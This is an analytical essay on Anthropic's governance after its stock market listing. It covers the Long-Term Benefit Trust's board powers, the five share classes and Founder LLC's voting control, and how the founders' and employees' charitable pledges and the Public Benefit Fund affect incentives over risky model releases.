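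The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to study AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors without a vote from managers or investors. The short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the job, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the others.

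The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. It shares Anthropic's aim, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Since the Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue the trustees if they break its rules. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the designers' account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company can do so, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Both have a financial stake, so they would be quicker to sue trustees who cost the company money than trustees who did nothing. By contrast, OpenAI's charity answers to two attorneys general, who are not shareholders.

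### How the Trust filled its seats

Anthropic phased in the Trust's majority because it wanted room to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or fundraising, but the Trust was to have its majority within four years in any case. One milestone was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the company's founding legal document. Anthropic passed that sum quickly; TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that it had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone.

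In December 2023 the Trust could still elect only one director, a company spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the Trust's other choices as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, although Liddell's inclusion is inferred by elimination. With Kreps, they gave the Trust its majority before the deadline.

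The Trust lost its board majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. On 7 October the trustees had still not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. As loops reads the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote, so for more than four months Dario Amodei would have decided any question on which the two groups disagreed. The trustees still had the power to restore their majority by choosing a director.

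The Trust itself has also had vacancies. Of the first five trustees, only Shah, who chairs it, remains. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, bringing the Trust to four members. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become an Anthropic executive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October that Stubbs had filled one of the two vacancies. The fourth current trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

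### Five classes of shares

Anthropic publicly filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from financial ownership more fully than is usual even at founder-controlled companies.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
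| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, but has no vote on general matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven co-founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. It owns a single Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays on has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. Founder LLC would win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9 even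 if every other shareholder voted against it.

Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It argues that the arrangement protects the mission from market pressure. This is partly right, because a fund that bought shares and wanted faster launches could not vote out a cautious director. Anthropic also warned investors that the arrangement would make it harder for an unwanted buyer to take over the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

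An Anthropic founder could sell or give away every share with economic rights and still have one of the seven founder votes. This is unusual, and it could help weaken financial bias. In many founder-controlled companies, control comes from special shares that founders must keep, so a founder who wants to stay in charge also has to stay exposed to the share price.

For now, though, the people who control the general vote have a lot of money at stake. The amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including certain stock options. A one-dollar change in the share price therefore changes each founder's wealth by roughly $240 million, before any donations. Founder LLC protects Anthropic from its outside investors' financial interests, but the Trust has to protect it from the financial interests of the founders.

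### Who elects the seven directors

The prospectus states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The Associated Press reported, in an article that Boston 25 News published shortly before the listing, that this majority depends on a seat the Trust does not fully control. The Trust elects three directors directly. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have most of the votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

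| How a director gets a seat | Before the listing | As a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4, one of them empty in October 2026 | 3 |
| The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| A vote of common shareholders | 2 | 0 |
| A vote of preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors | 1 | 0 |
| A general shareholder vote, with 50.1% for Founder LLC | 0 | 3 |

The founders gained the most from this change. Outside investors lost the seat that they used to fill separately, and the Trust can no longer fill its fourth seat alone. (An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the Trust's choices before the listing, in which case it lost less than the table suggests.)

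Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors on their nominating committees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust has power over most of its board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's majority therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust's fourth director.

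There is a reasonable case for this condition. Four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman without a plan that the staff would accept, and a seventh director trusted by both sides might prevent a similar collapse at Anthropic. Requiring agreement also stops a few trustees who know little about the company from quickly taking over its board. But a candidate the founders accept is less likely than the Trust's other choices to oppose them over a release they badly want.

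Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Outside shareholders would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors they elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company until that point and the Trust to run it afterward.

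### A release that the trustees want to stop

Suppose the researcher from the opening chapter works at Anthropic. In one test, her model did something nobody can explain, and the launch is nine days away. The trustees hear about this and want to delay the release by two months, but the founders want to go ahead. The table shows what the trustees could do. The times are rough guesses, since no published rule sets them.

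| Step | Who decides | Who could block it | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out about the test | Staff and managers who report to the trustees | Anyone who leaves it out | Unknown |
| Advise the managers to wait | The trustees | The chief executive, by declining | A day or two |
| Have the board order a delay | At least four of seven directors | Four directors who favour release | Several days |
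| Replace any of the Trust's own three directors | The trustees | Trustees who disagree with one another | A day to remove, weeks or months to recruit |
| Replace the seventh director | The trustees, with the nominating committee | The committee | Weeks, or never |
| Have the new board order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | At least four of seven directors | Possibly founders and employees together, by overruling the Trust | Several days, if nobody overrules it |

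Kahn writes that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks. But they cannot order a delay, and they cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus still lets the Trust act only through its choice of directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release without replacing anybody.

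So the trustees need four votes on the board. The founders can count on the Amodeis, who are both directors, and probably on the third shareholder-elected director. All four other directors would then have to support the delay. If each of the Trust's three directors has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the seventh director has a 50 per cent chance, and they decide independently, the chance that all four support it is about 26 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5).

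The trustees are not allowed to tell these directors how to vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with them "will have to go through the effort of removing directors", and might not be able to remove a majority. In the example, if the trustees replaced every doubtful director they had chosen, the chance of a delay would rise from 26 to 50 per cent. It could not rise further because the seventh director would then have the deciding vote. Under the pre-listing certificate, the Trust could have replaced that director as well.

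The Trust could remove directors quickly because it is the only holder of Class T, and Delaware law usually lets a shareholder act by signing a document instead of calling a meeting, unless the company's certificate forbids it. But it has to find replacements first. If the trustees removed two directors without replacements ready, they would have two fewer votes against the release. They had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, and the launch is in nine days. The trustees would also have to agree, and while there are four of them they could split evenly.

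They therefore have little chance of stopping this launch against determined opposition, unless their three directors and the seventh already share their view. They could still influence the next launch. Directors who know the Trust can replace them have a reason to take its advice seriously, and the founders might accept a short delay to avoid a public dispute.

This is closer to what Anthropic intended. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and wanted it to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. On this view, the trustees' most important work is choosing directors, months or years before a disputed release. Their choice of Narasimhan fits this purpose. Anthropic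 wrote when he joined that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience with products that must pass tests before they can be sold. He and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

If the trustees did win a vote, they would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, when staff threatened to leave. TIME reported that on the weekend of the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He was clearly right at the time, when the Trust elected only one of five directors. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. Four willing directors could now dismiss Amodei,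 and the staff could threaten to leave with him and the other founders.

Anthropic's trustees have weaker powers than OpenAI's Foundation, but they lack the Foundation's large financial incentive not to use them. A delay that cut OpenAI's valuation by 5 per cent would cost the Foundation billions of dollars, while the Trust would lose nothing from the same fall at Anthropic.

### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

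Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called the Trust an experiment and described these provisions as a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience and expected the stakes to get higher.

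Giving investors some way to end the Trust makes sense. Jesse Fried, a law professor who studied the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, argued that its independent directors could damage its parent company, Unilever, as much as they liked, and that Unilever could not easily remove them (Fortune, 2026). According to Fried, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. That would prevent trustees from wrecking the company through foolishness or spite. But investors who had persuaded themselves that a profitable and dangerous release carried little risk might see trustees who stopped it as just as destructive.

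The best-known criticism of the Trust is AI Lab Watch's 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or the agreement that governs the Trust, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that shareholders disliked. The post argued that such a body exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do so. It did not claim to have proved the Trust powerless.

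Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware supplies for a fee, provides part of an answer. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause with two possible routes, though its author was not certain that this was the failsafe Anthropic had described.

- Three groups agree: a required proportion of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A shares from an early funding round, and at least 75 per cent of the votes of the other preferred shares.
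- Holders of at least 85 per cent of all general votes agree, not counting the Trust's.

If this was the failsafe, outside investors could not easily have used it alone. The founders could have blocked the first route by refusing, and any group with slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes could have blocked the second. The Trust would have been fairly safe from investors who wanted higher profits as long as the founders wanted to keep it, but much less safe if the founders had also wanted to be released from it.

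Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops found no clause in the new version that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Shareholders can convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes consent. From this, loops concludes that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement. The inference is reasonable because Anthropic had announced such a mechanism and the certificate no longer contained one.

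The prospectus then introduced new classes of shares, from which Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The share classes are consistent with his reading. Founder LLC's 50.1 per cent applies to general matters and to directors other than the Class T directors, so the founders cannot replace the Trust's three directors through an ordinary vote. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry no financial rights and vote only on "certain limited matters". Such a class could give staff a say in exceptional decisions, such as whether to overrule the Trust. The description of the Trust's authority also includes the word "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. KSL adds that Anthropic has planned for the possible disappearance of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

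If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the Trust has moved away from outside investors and towards people who work at the company. Employees know more about its models than an investment fund does, and many joined because they care about safety. The founders would also need employees' support to override the Trust, so employees who agreed with the trustees could block the attempt. But founders and employees both own shares and would lose money from a long delay. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman. A similar majority at Anthropic might not have to threaten to leave, because it could vote with the founders to override the Trust. That would be more orderly, but employees' power to undermine oversight, a weakness of OpenAI's nonprofit control, would be a legal right at Anthropic.

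The Trust's strength depends on details that Anthropic had not published by early October 2026, when loops called on it to release both the trust agreement and the voting agreement. The trust agreement may contain further rules on how trustees choose their successors. The voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, could require it to elect directors in a particular way. Assessing the override requires knowing what proportion of employees must support it and how quickly they could vote. The trustees could delay a release for two months if an override took six months, but probably not if it took a week.

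### Independent trustees, interested informants

The trustees' financial independence is the strongest part of the design. Anthropic (2026) confirmed when Bernanke joined that they own no equity, and they receive pay only for their work on the Trust, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic îl aduce pe fostul preşedinte al Rezervei Federale*. If a trustee recommends a two-month delay and the share price falls, the trustee loses no money, while a founder might lose billions.

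This independence has limits. Cuéllar went directly from overseeing Anthropic as a trustee to working for it. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job, which often comes with shares, has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove most of that temptation. Shah's reported role in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive shares in the company, could also give him an interest in its valuation, though not a personal one.

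Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested but does not make the same claim about the directors they elect. It noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with shareholders'. If the directors elected by the Trust own Anthropic shares, everyone who votes on a release may have a financial stake in it, since the trustees can only elect directors and cannot vote on releases themselves.

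The trustees also depend on others for information. The Class T share entitles them to notice of certain actions, which, according to loops, include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. These two categories don't cover an ordinary product launch. Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, the company gave the Trust its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. But most of the people who write such reports own shares, as do the managers who can explain an odd result to the trustees.

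In the researcher's case, a report might give the unexplained test one line in an appendix, and a reader would need technical knowledge to see why that line mattered. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but the four serving in October 2026 are known mainly for global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

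Anthropic might reply that a board does not need to consist of specialists, and that Stubbs, a physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, knows how to question an experiment. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That habit is valuable in a trustee, but he can only question experiments he hears about. Stubbs is also a professor, and Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation. A few technical staff who worked only for the Trust, with access to raw test results and no Anthropic shares, could look for results that a busy trustee would miss.

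## The Anthropic founders' pledge, employee donations and the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but most of the people they depend on do. Three charitable commitments might reduce the bias those shares create. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which is the largest of the three commitments and the easiest to withdraw. Employees have pledged shares that the company will match, and Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The company says these commitments cover roughly a fifth of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

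### Who controls the shares

Dario Amodei first made the pledge in January 2026, in an essay on AI's dangers. He argued that people who got rich from the technology had a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Anthropic's prospectus confirmed in October that all seven founders had made the pledge. But it described their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A founder could therefore back out without breaking a contract. Each founder also decides when to give and to whom, and may use a charity, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. Gifts to a donor-advised fund, a type of charitable account, are irrevocable, but the donor still advises where the money goes and when.

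The pledge covers the founders' Anthropic equity, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes it as a pledge of 80 per cent of their wealth, which would also include their cash and other investments.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation programme, choosing how many shares to pledge and which causes to support. For each share given, Anthropic adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, from UA.News, reports that the company had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. It also cites TechCrunch's estimates that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. If those figures are right, Anthropic matches each pledged share with 2.3 more on average, and about two-thirds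 of the pledged stock qualifies for the 3-for-1 rate.

The Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, received 846.8 million shares. Unlike a charitable foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. By late November it had not published the Fund's governance rules or a timetable for spending.

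| Commitment | Who decides | What binds them | Worth at $83 a share | When shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | Each founder | Reputation | $112 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employee donations, with the match | Each employee, then Anthropic | Employees still have to make the gift; Anthropic has reserved shares to match it | About $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
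| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | The company's public promises | About $70 billion | No timetable yet |

The dates come from lock-ups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing. Most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though the timing of the company's quarterly results could release both groups earlier. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before spring. So the people who have pledged most of the stock will still hold it during the company's first months on the market, and they have a reason to want a high price when the lock-ups end.

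### What the founders sold and what they still hold

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares at the listing, according to Financial Express. At the listing price of $83, each sale raised $280 million before fees and tax. Anthropic had originally marketed the shares at $70 to $78. At $74, the middle of that range, each sale would have raised almost exactly $250 million, so the founders probably chose that sum first and calculated the number of shares from it.

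The sale gave each founder more cash than most people could spend in a lifetime, but it reduced their holdings by only 1.4 per cent. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares, worth $384 million at the listing price, that belong to donor-advised funds. He probably donated those shares himself, which would mean he has already given away about 2 per cent of his original stake while keeping the votes.

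At the listing price, the average founder's original 242 million shares were worth $20.1 billion. Fulfilling the pledge would mean giving away $16.1 billion and keeping $4.0 billion. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the value of the whole holding by $2.0 billion, of which the founder would personally lose $0.4 billion.

The shares soon fell by that much, from $97.17 at the close of their first day of trading, 19 November, to $87.64 two trading days later. A founder with 239 million shares, roughly the average after the sale, lost about $2.3 billion on paper, including some $460 million from the fifth he intends to keep. Nothing suggests that a safety decision caused the drop, but a long delay to an important model could plausibly cause a similar one.

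### What giving away four-fifths does to incentives

How strongly $0.4 billion would influence a founder depends on how much they value extra money when they already have billions. Two simple assumptions about this lead to very different conclusions. Nobody has measured the seven founders' preferences, so these conclusions are deductions from the assumptions, not findings about the founders.

First assume that satisfaction rises linearly with money, so a founder's twentieth billion is worth as much to him as his first. The pledge then cuts the share price's influence on him to a fifth. In the release described in the opening chapter, which had a 12 per cent chance of disaster, shareholders as a group could expect to gain $28 billion. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the average founder's stake is about 1.3 per cent of the company, so his expected gain would be $375 million. The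 pledge would reduce it to $75 million, which his conscience or his concern for the company's reputation could more easily outweigh.

Now assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, which means that every doubling adds the same amount. Without the pledge, doubling the valuation takes a founder's wealth W from $20.1 billion to $40.2 billion. With the pledge, it takes what he keeps from $4.0 billion to $8.0 billion. Both are doublings, so he gains equally from them:

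ln(0.2 × 2W) − ln(0.2 × W) = ln(2W) − ln(W) = ln 2.

The pledge makes him poorer but does not reduce how much he wants the valuation to double. The logarithmic assumption is usually the more realistic of the two for somebody this rich, because few people would care as much about their twentieth billion as about their first.

Under either assumption, the pledge does not change how much danger he would accept for his own gain. With linear preferences, his limit stays at the opening chapter's 17 per cent. With logarithmic preferences and all his wealth in the company, he dislikes large losses more, so his limit is about 14 per cent with or without the pledge. Both limits are well above the 6 per cent limit for everyone together.

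Cash alters the logarithmic result slightly. A founder with $280 million in cash from the listing does not quite double his wealth when the share price doubles, and the less stock he keeps, the more this matters. Pledging 80 per cent of his shares reduces the satisfaction he gains from a doubled valuation by about 4 per cent, while pledging 99 per cent would roughly halve it. A large pledge can therefore leave the incentive almost intact if the remaining shares are still most of his wealth.

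Satisfaction might also stop rising at some level of wealth, perhaps in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A founder past that point would gain nothing personally from a higher share price even if he kept every share, so he would have no selfish motive for the pledge to weaken. He might still want the valuation to rise because that would benefit the causes he supports.

### Donors want a high valuation too

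Suppose a founder values a dollar for his chosen causes at g times a dollar for himself. When his holding gains a dollar, he keeps 20 cents and the causes get 80, so the gain is worth 0.2 + 0.8g to him. If he doesn't care about the causes at all, the pledge cuts the pull of the share price to a fifth. If he cares about them half as much as about his own wealth, the pull falls only to three-fifths, and if he cares equally it doesn't fall. If g is 2, because he thinks a dollar does twice as much good in a poor country as in his own account, the pull rises to 1.8 times what it would be for a founder who gave nothing away. (Such a person would probably have planned to give most of the money away even without a public pledge, so the pledge may only reveal the motive.)

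The company's match strengthens this effect for employees. An employee with 10,000 shares might pledge half of them at the 3-for-1 rate. She keeps 5,000, and her causes receive 20,000. If the price falls by 10 per cent from $83, she loses $41,500 instead of $83,000, but her causes lose $166,000. If she values a dollar for her causes as much as 50 cents for herself, she now cares about the price as if she owned 15,000 shares.

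On these assumptions, anyone who finds the match worthwhile ends up with a greater interest in the share price. Giving up one share to send four to charity is worthwhile only to someone who values a donated dollar at more than 25 cents, and for her, every dollar added to the share price is worth more after the pledge than before. At the 1-for-1 rate, the threshold is 50 cents. This reasoning does not cover someone who gives from a sense of duty and stops thinking about the money once it is gone. But it suggests that a programme designed to encourage generosity could make its most committed members more sensitive to the valuation.

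The Fund adds a similar interest at the level of the company. Anthropic's board may give it another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the $83 listing price. At a starting valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Fund's 5 per cent is worth $75 billion. After the first such rise, it could hold 7 per cent of a $2.25 trillion company, worth $157.5 billion before allowing for dilution. The Fund's stake would then have more than doubled in value after a 50 per cent rise in the company's value.

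The extra 2 per cent becomes available only if the share price reaches $124.50, when it would be worth $45 billion. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first morning of trading, more than two-thirds of the way to that threshold. An executive who hopes to spend the money on workers displaced by AI has a reason to want the price to reach it. However, the board can decline to add the shares, as Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out, and in October Anthropic had not said whether there would be a ceiling. The OpenAI Foundation's right to extra shares creates a similar temptation, but the Foundation controls OpenAI, whereas Anthropic controls the Fund.

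Directors who own few shares can also have a charitable interest in the share price. Reed Hastings, one of the Trust's directors, personally holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. Financial Express reported that a donor-advised fund he established had expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares at the listing. If it bought the full amount, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost Hastings $78,000 and the fund $30 million. None of the fund's money could return to him, but he would vote on a risky release knowing that the decision could affect how much he can direct to charity. Vas Narasimhan, another of the Trust's directors, has a more ordinary stake of about 176,000 shares, worth $14.6 million.

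A donor who cares enough about strangers to give them $16 billion may also care about the harm that a disaster would do to them, and refuse a dangerous release that a selfish founder would accept. But his estimate of the danger could still be biased, and he is less likely to distrust his own optimism about a model if he expects to spend the money on malaria treatments than if he wants a yacht.

### The case for the pledge

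Pledges could still select people who care less about money, and there is some evidence that Anthropic's founders are such people. Members of Giving What We Can, founded in Oxford in 2009, promise to give at least 10 per cent of their lifetime earnings to effective charities. Dario Amodei became its 43rd member in 2010, while a student, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also taken its pledge. Jared Kaplan recalls discussing with Amodei which causes could do the most good, during a car journey when both were doctoral students.

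Amodei's interest in giving therefore began 11 years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he did not invent that interest to reassure people about a stock market listing. But a student gives up very little by promising a tenth of a small income. Years of actual donations would be more convincing, since they would be expensive for someone who only wanted to look generous.

The 80 per cent pledge has a related weakness as a signal of motive, because an insincere founder could also have signed it, enjoyed the credit and then delayed. Anthropic has put the pledge in its prospectus and about half of its employees have made pledges of their own, so a founder who withdrew and kept his billions might lose the respect of colleagues whose work he needs. But that mostly penalises open withdrawal, and a founder can avoid withdrawing openly by never setting a date for his donations.

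Takvim reports that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the 10 per cent pledge, a small number compared with the company's 5,300 employees. They include Amanda Askell, who works on the ethical framework for Anthropic's models, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Many more joined the company's own programme, but its 3-for-1 match might persuade someone with only a mild interest in charity, so joining it is weaker evidence of what kind of people work there. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control, had also pledged. His departure fits the idea that people who pledge put their concerns before the company, but it is a single case.

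Sam Bankman-Fried is a prominent counterexample. He was a member of Giving What We Can and one of the best-known advocates of earning as much as possible in order to give it away. He was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud connected with his cryptocurrency business. A pledge to donate evidently does not stop a person from taking serious risks at other people's expense, and believing that the profits will do a lot of good might make those risks easier to justify.

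The pledge probably reflects the real motives of several founders, at least in part. It may also help recruit people who worry about AI's dangers and discourage some who mainly want to be rich. Its effect on who joins the company could matter more than the reduction in anyone's financial incentives, but nobody has compared the judgements of employees who pledged with those of colleagues who did not.

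### The record of the Giving Pledge

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates helped to start in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to donate at least half of their wealth over their lifetimes. It began with 40 signatories and had nearly 260 by the end of 2025, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). The Institute for Policy Studies, a research group, found that the combined wealth of the original American signatories had risen by 283 per cent in 15 years. Much of what they gave went to private foundations instead of directly to working charities.

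The group's wealth rose by 283 per cent, or more than 9 per cent a year, even after its donations. A typical member who had $10 billion in 2010 would have about $38 billion now, and giving away half would take $19 billion instead of $5 billion. She would not have broken her pledge, because she has the rest of her life to fulfil it. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Rich donors' habits have long varied. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his fortune before he died, while the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little.

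Anthropic's donors may give faster. Soskis expects people who see AI as both dangerous and full of promise to feel more urgency than earlier donors did. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that at least one founder would donate within weeks to a government savings programme for children. But finding good uses for so much money could slow the donors down. At $87.64 a share, the employee programme and the Fund were worth about $144 billion, nearly a quarter of what Americans give to charity in a year, and the founders' pledge would add to that.

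The timing of a gift matters as much as its size in reducing financial bias. A founder who leaves 80 per cent of his shares to charity when he dies will have kept his promise in full, but he will have held all of them while he helped decide whether models were safe to release.

### Promises, completed gifts and early sales

Once the lock-up ends, a founder could reduce his exposure to the share price without waiting that long, by putting the shares in a donor-advised fund or selling them. The table applies the main options to 80 per cent of a holding of 242 million shares at $83, excluding taxes.

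| What he does with 80% of his shares | What he keeps | His own loss if the price falls 10% | His causes' loss | Can he reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them and makes no pledge | $20.1 billion | $2.0 billion | None | Not applicable |
| Pledges them but has not yet given them | $4.0 billion, if he keeps the promise | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Gives them to a donor-advised fund that holds them | $4.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | No |
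| Gives them to a donor-advised fund that sells them | $4.0 billion | $0.4 billion | None | No |
| Sells them and invests the money elsewhere | $20.1 billion | $0.4 billion | None | Only by buying shares again |

After completing a gift, a donor is no longer tempted to break the promise but still has an interest in the share price until the fund sells the shares. Critics of donor-advised funds object that money can sit in them for years, since the funds have no annual payout requirement. That is a fair complaint on behalf of charities, but the delay matters less for the donor's impartiality. Once the fund has sold the shares and bought government bonds, for example, the money no longer depends on Anthropic's next release.

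If a founder's satisfaction follows the logarithm of his wealth, selling shares weakens his personal incentive more than donating them. After he sells 80 per cent of his shares, a doubling of the share price raises his wealth only from $20.1 billion to $24.1 billion, and he gains about a quarter as much satisfaction as he would have before the sale. If he had donated those shares instead, his remaining $4.0 billion would still double, so he would gain as much satisfaction as before. Selling brings him less admiration than donating and does nothing directly for the public, but it leaves him with much less reason to care how investors react to a delay.

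Anthropic has let staff sell some shares early. In a 2025 buyback, employees with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee with $50 million of shares could therefore have sold only 4 per cent. Insiders including the finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares in another offer in April 2026 at $25.90 each, Financial Express reported. The listing price seven months later was 3.2 times as high, so an employee who sold $2 million of stock in April gave up a further $4.4 million. People who expect such growth will be reluctant to diversify, so early sales may do least to change the incentives of those most optimistic about the company.

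There would also be a practical limit on how fast the founders could sell. Four-fifths of their combined holdings is about 1.3 billion shares, more than the 980 million sold in the entire listing. Selling that many quickly would push the price down, and investors might conclude that the founders had lost confidence. Selling gradually on dates fixed in advance would partly avoid these problems and prevent founders from timing sales based on what they knew about the next model.

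In 2025, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. This goes further than a promise because they cannot later decide to keep the stake, though they can still care about what it could pay for.

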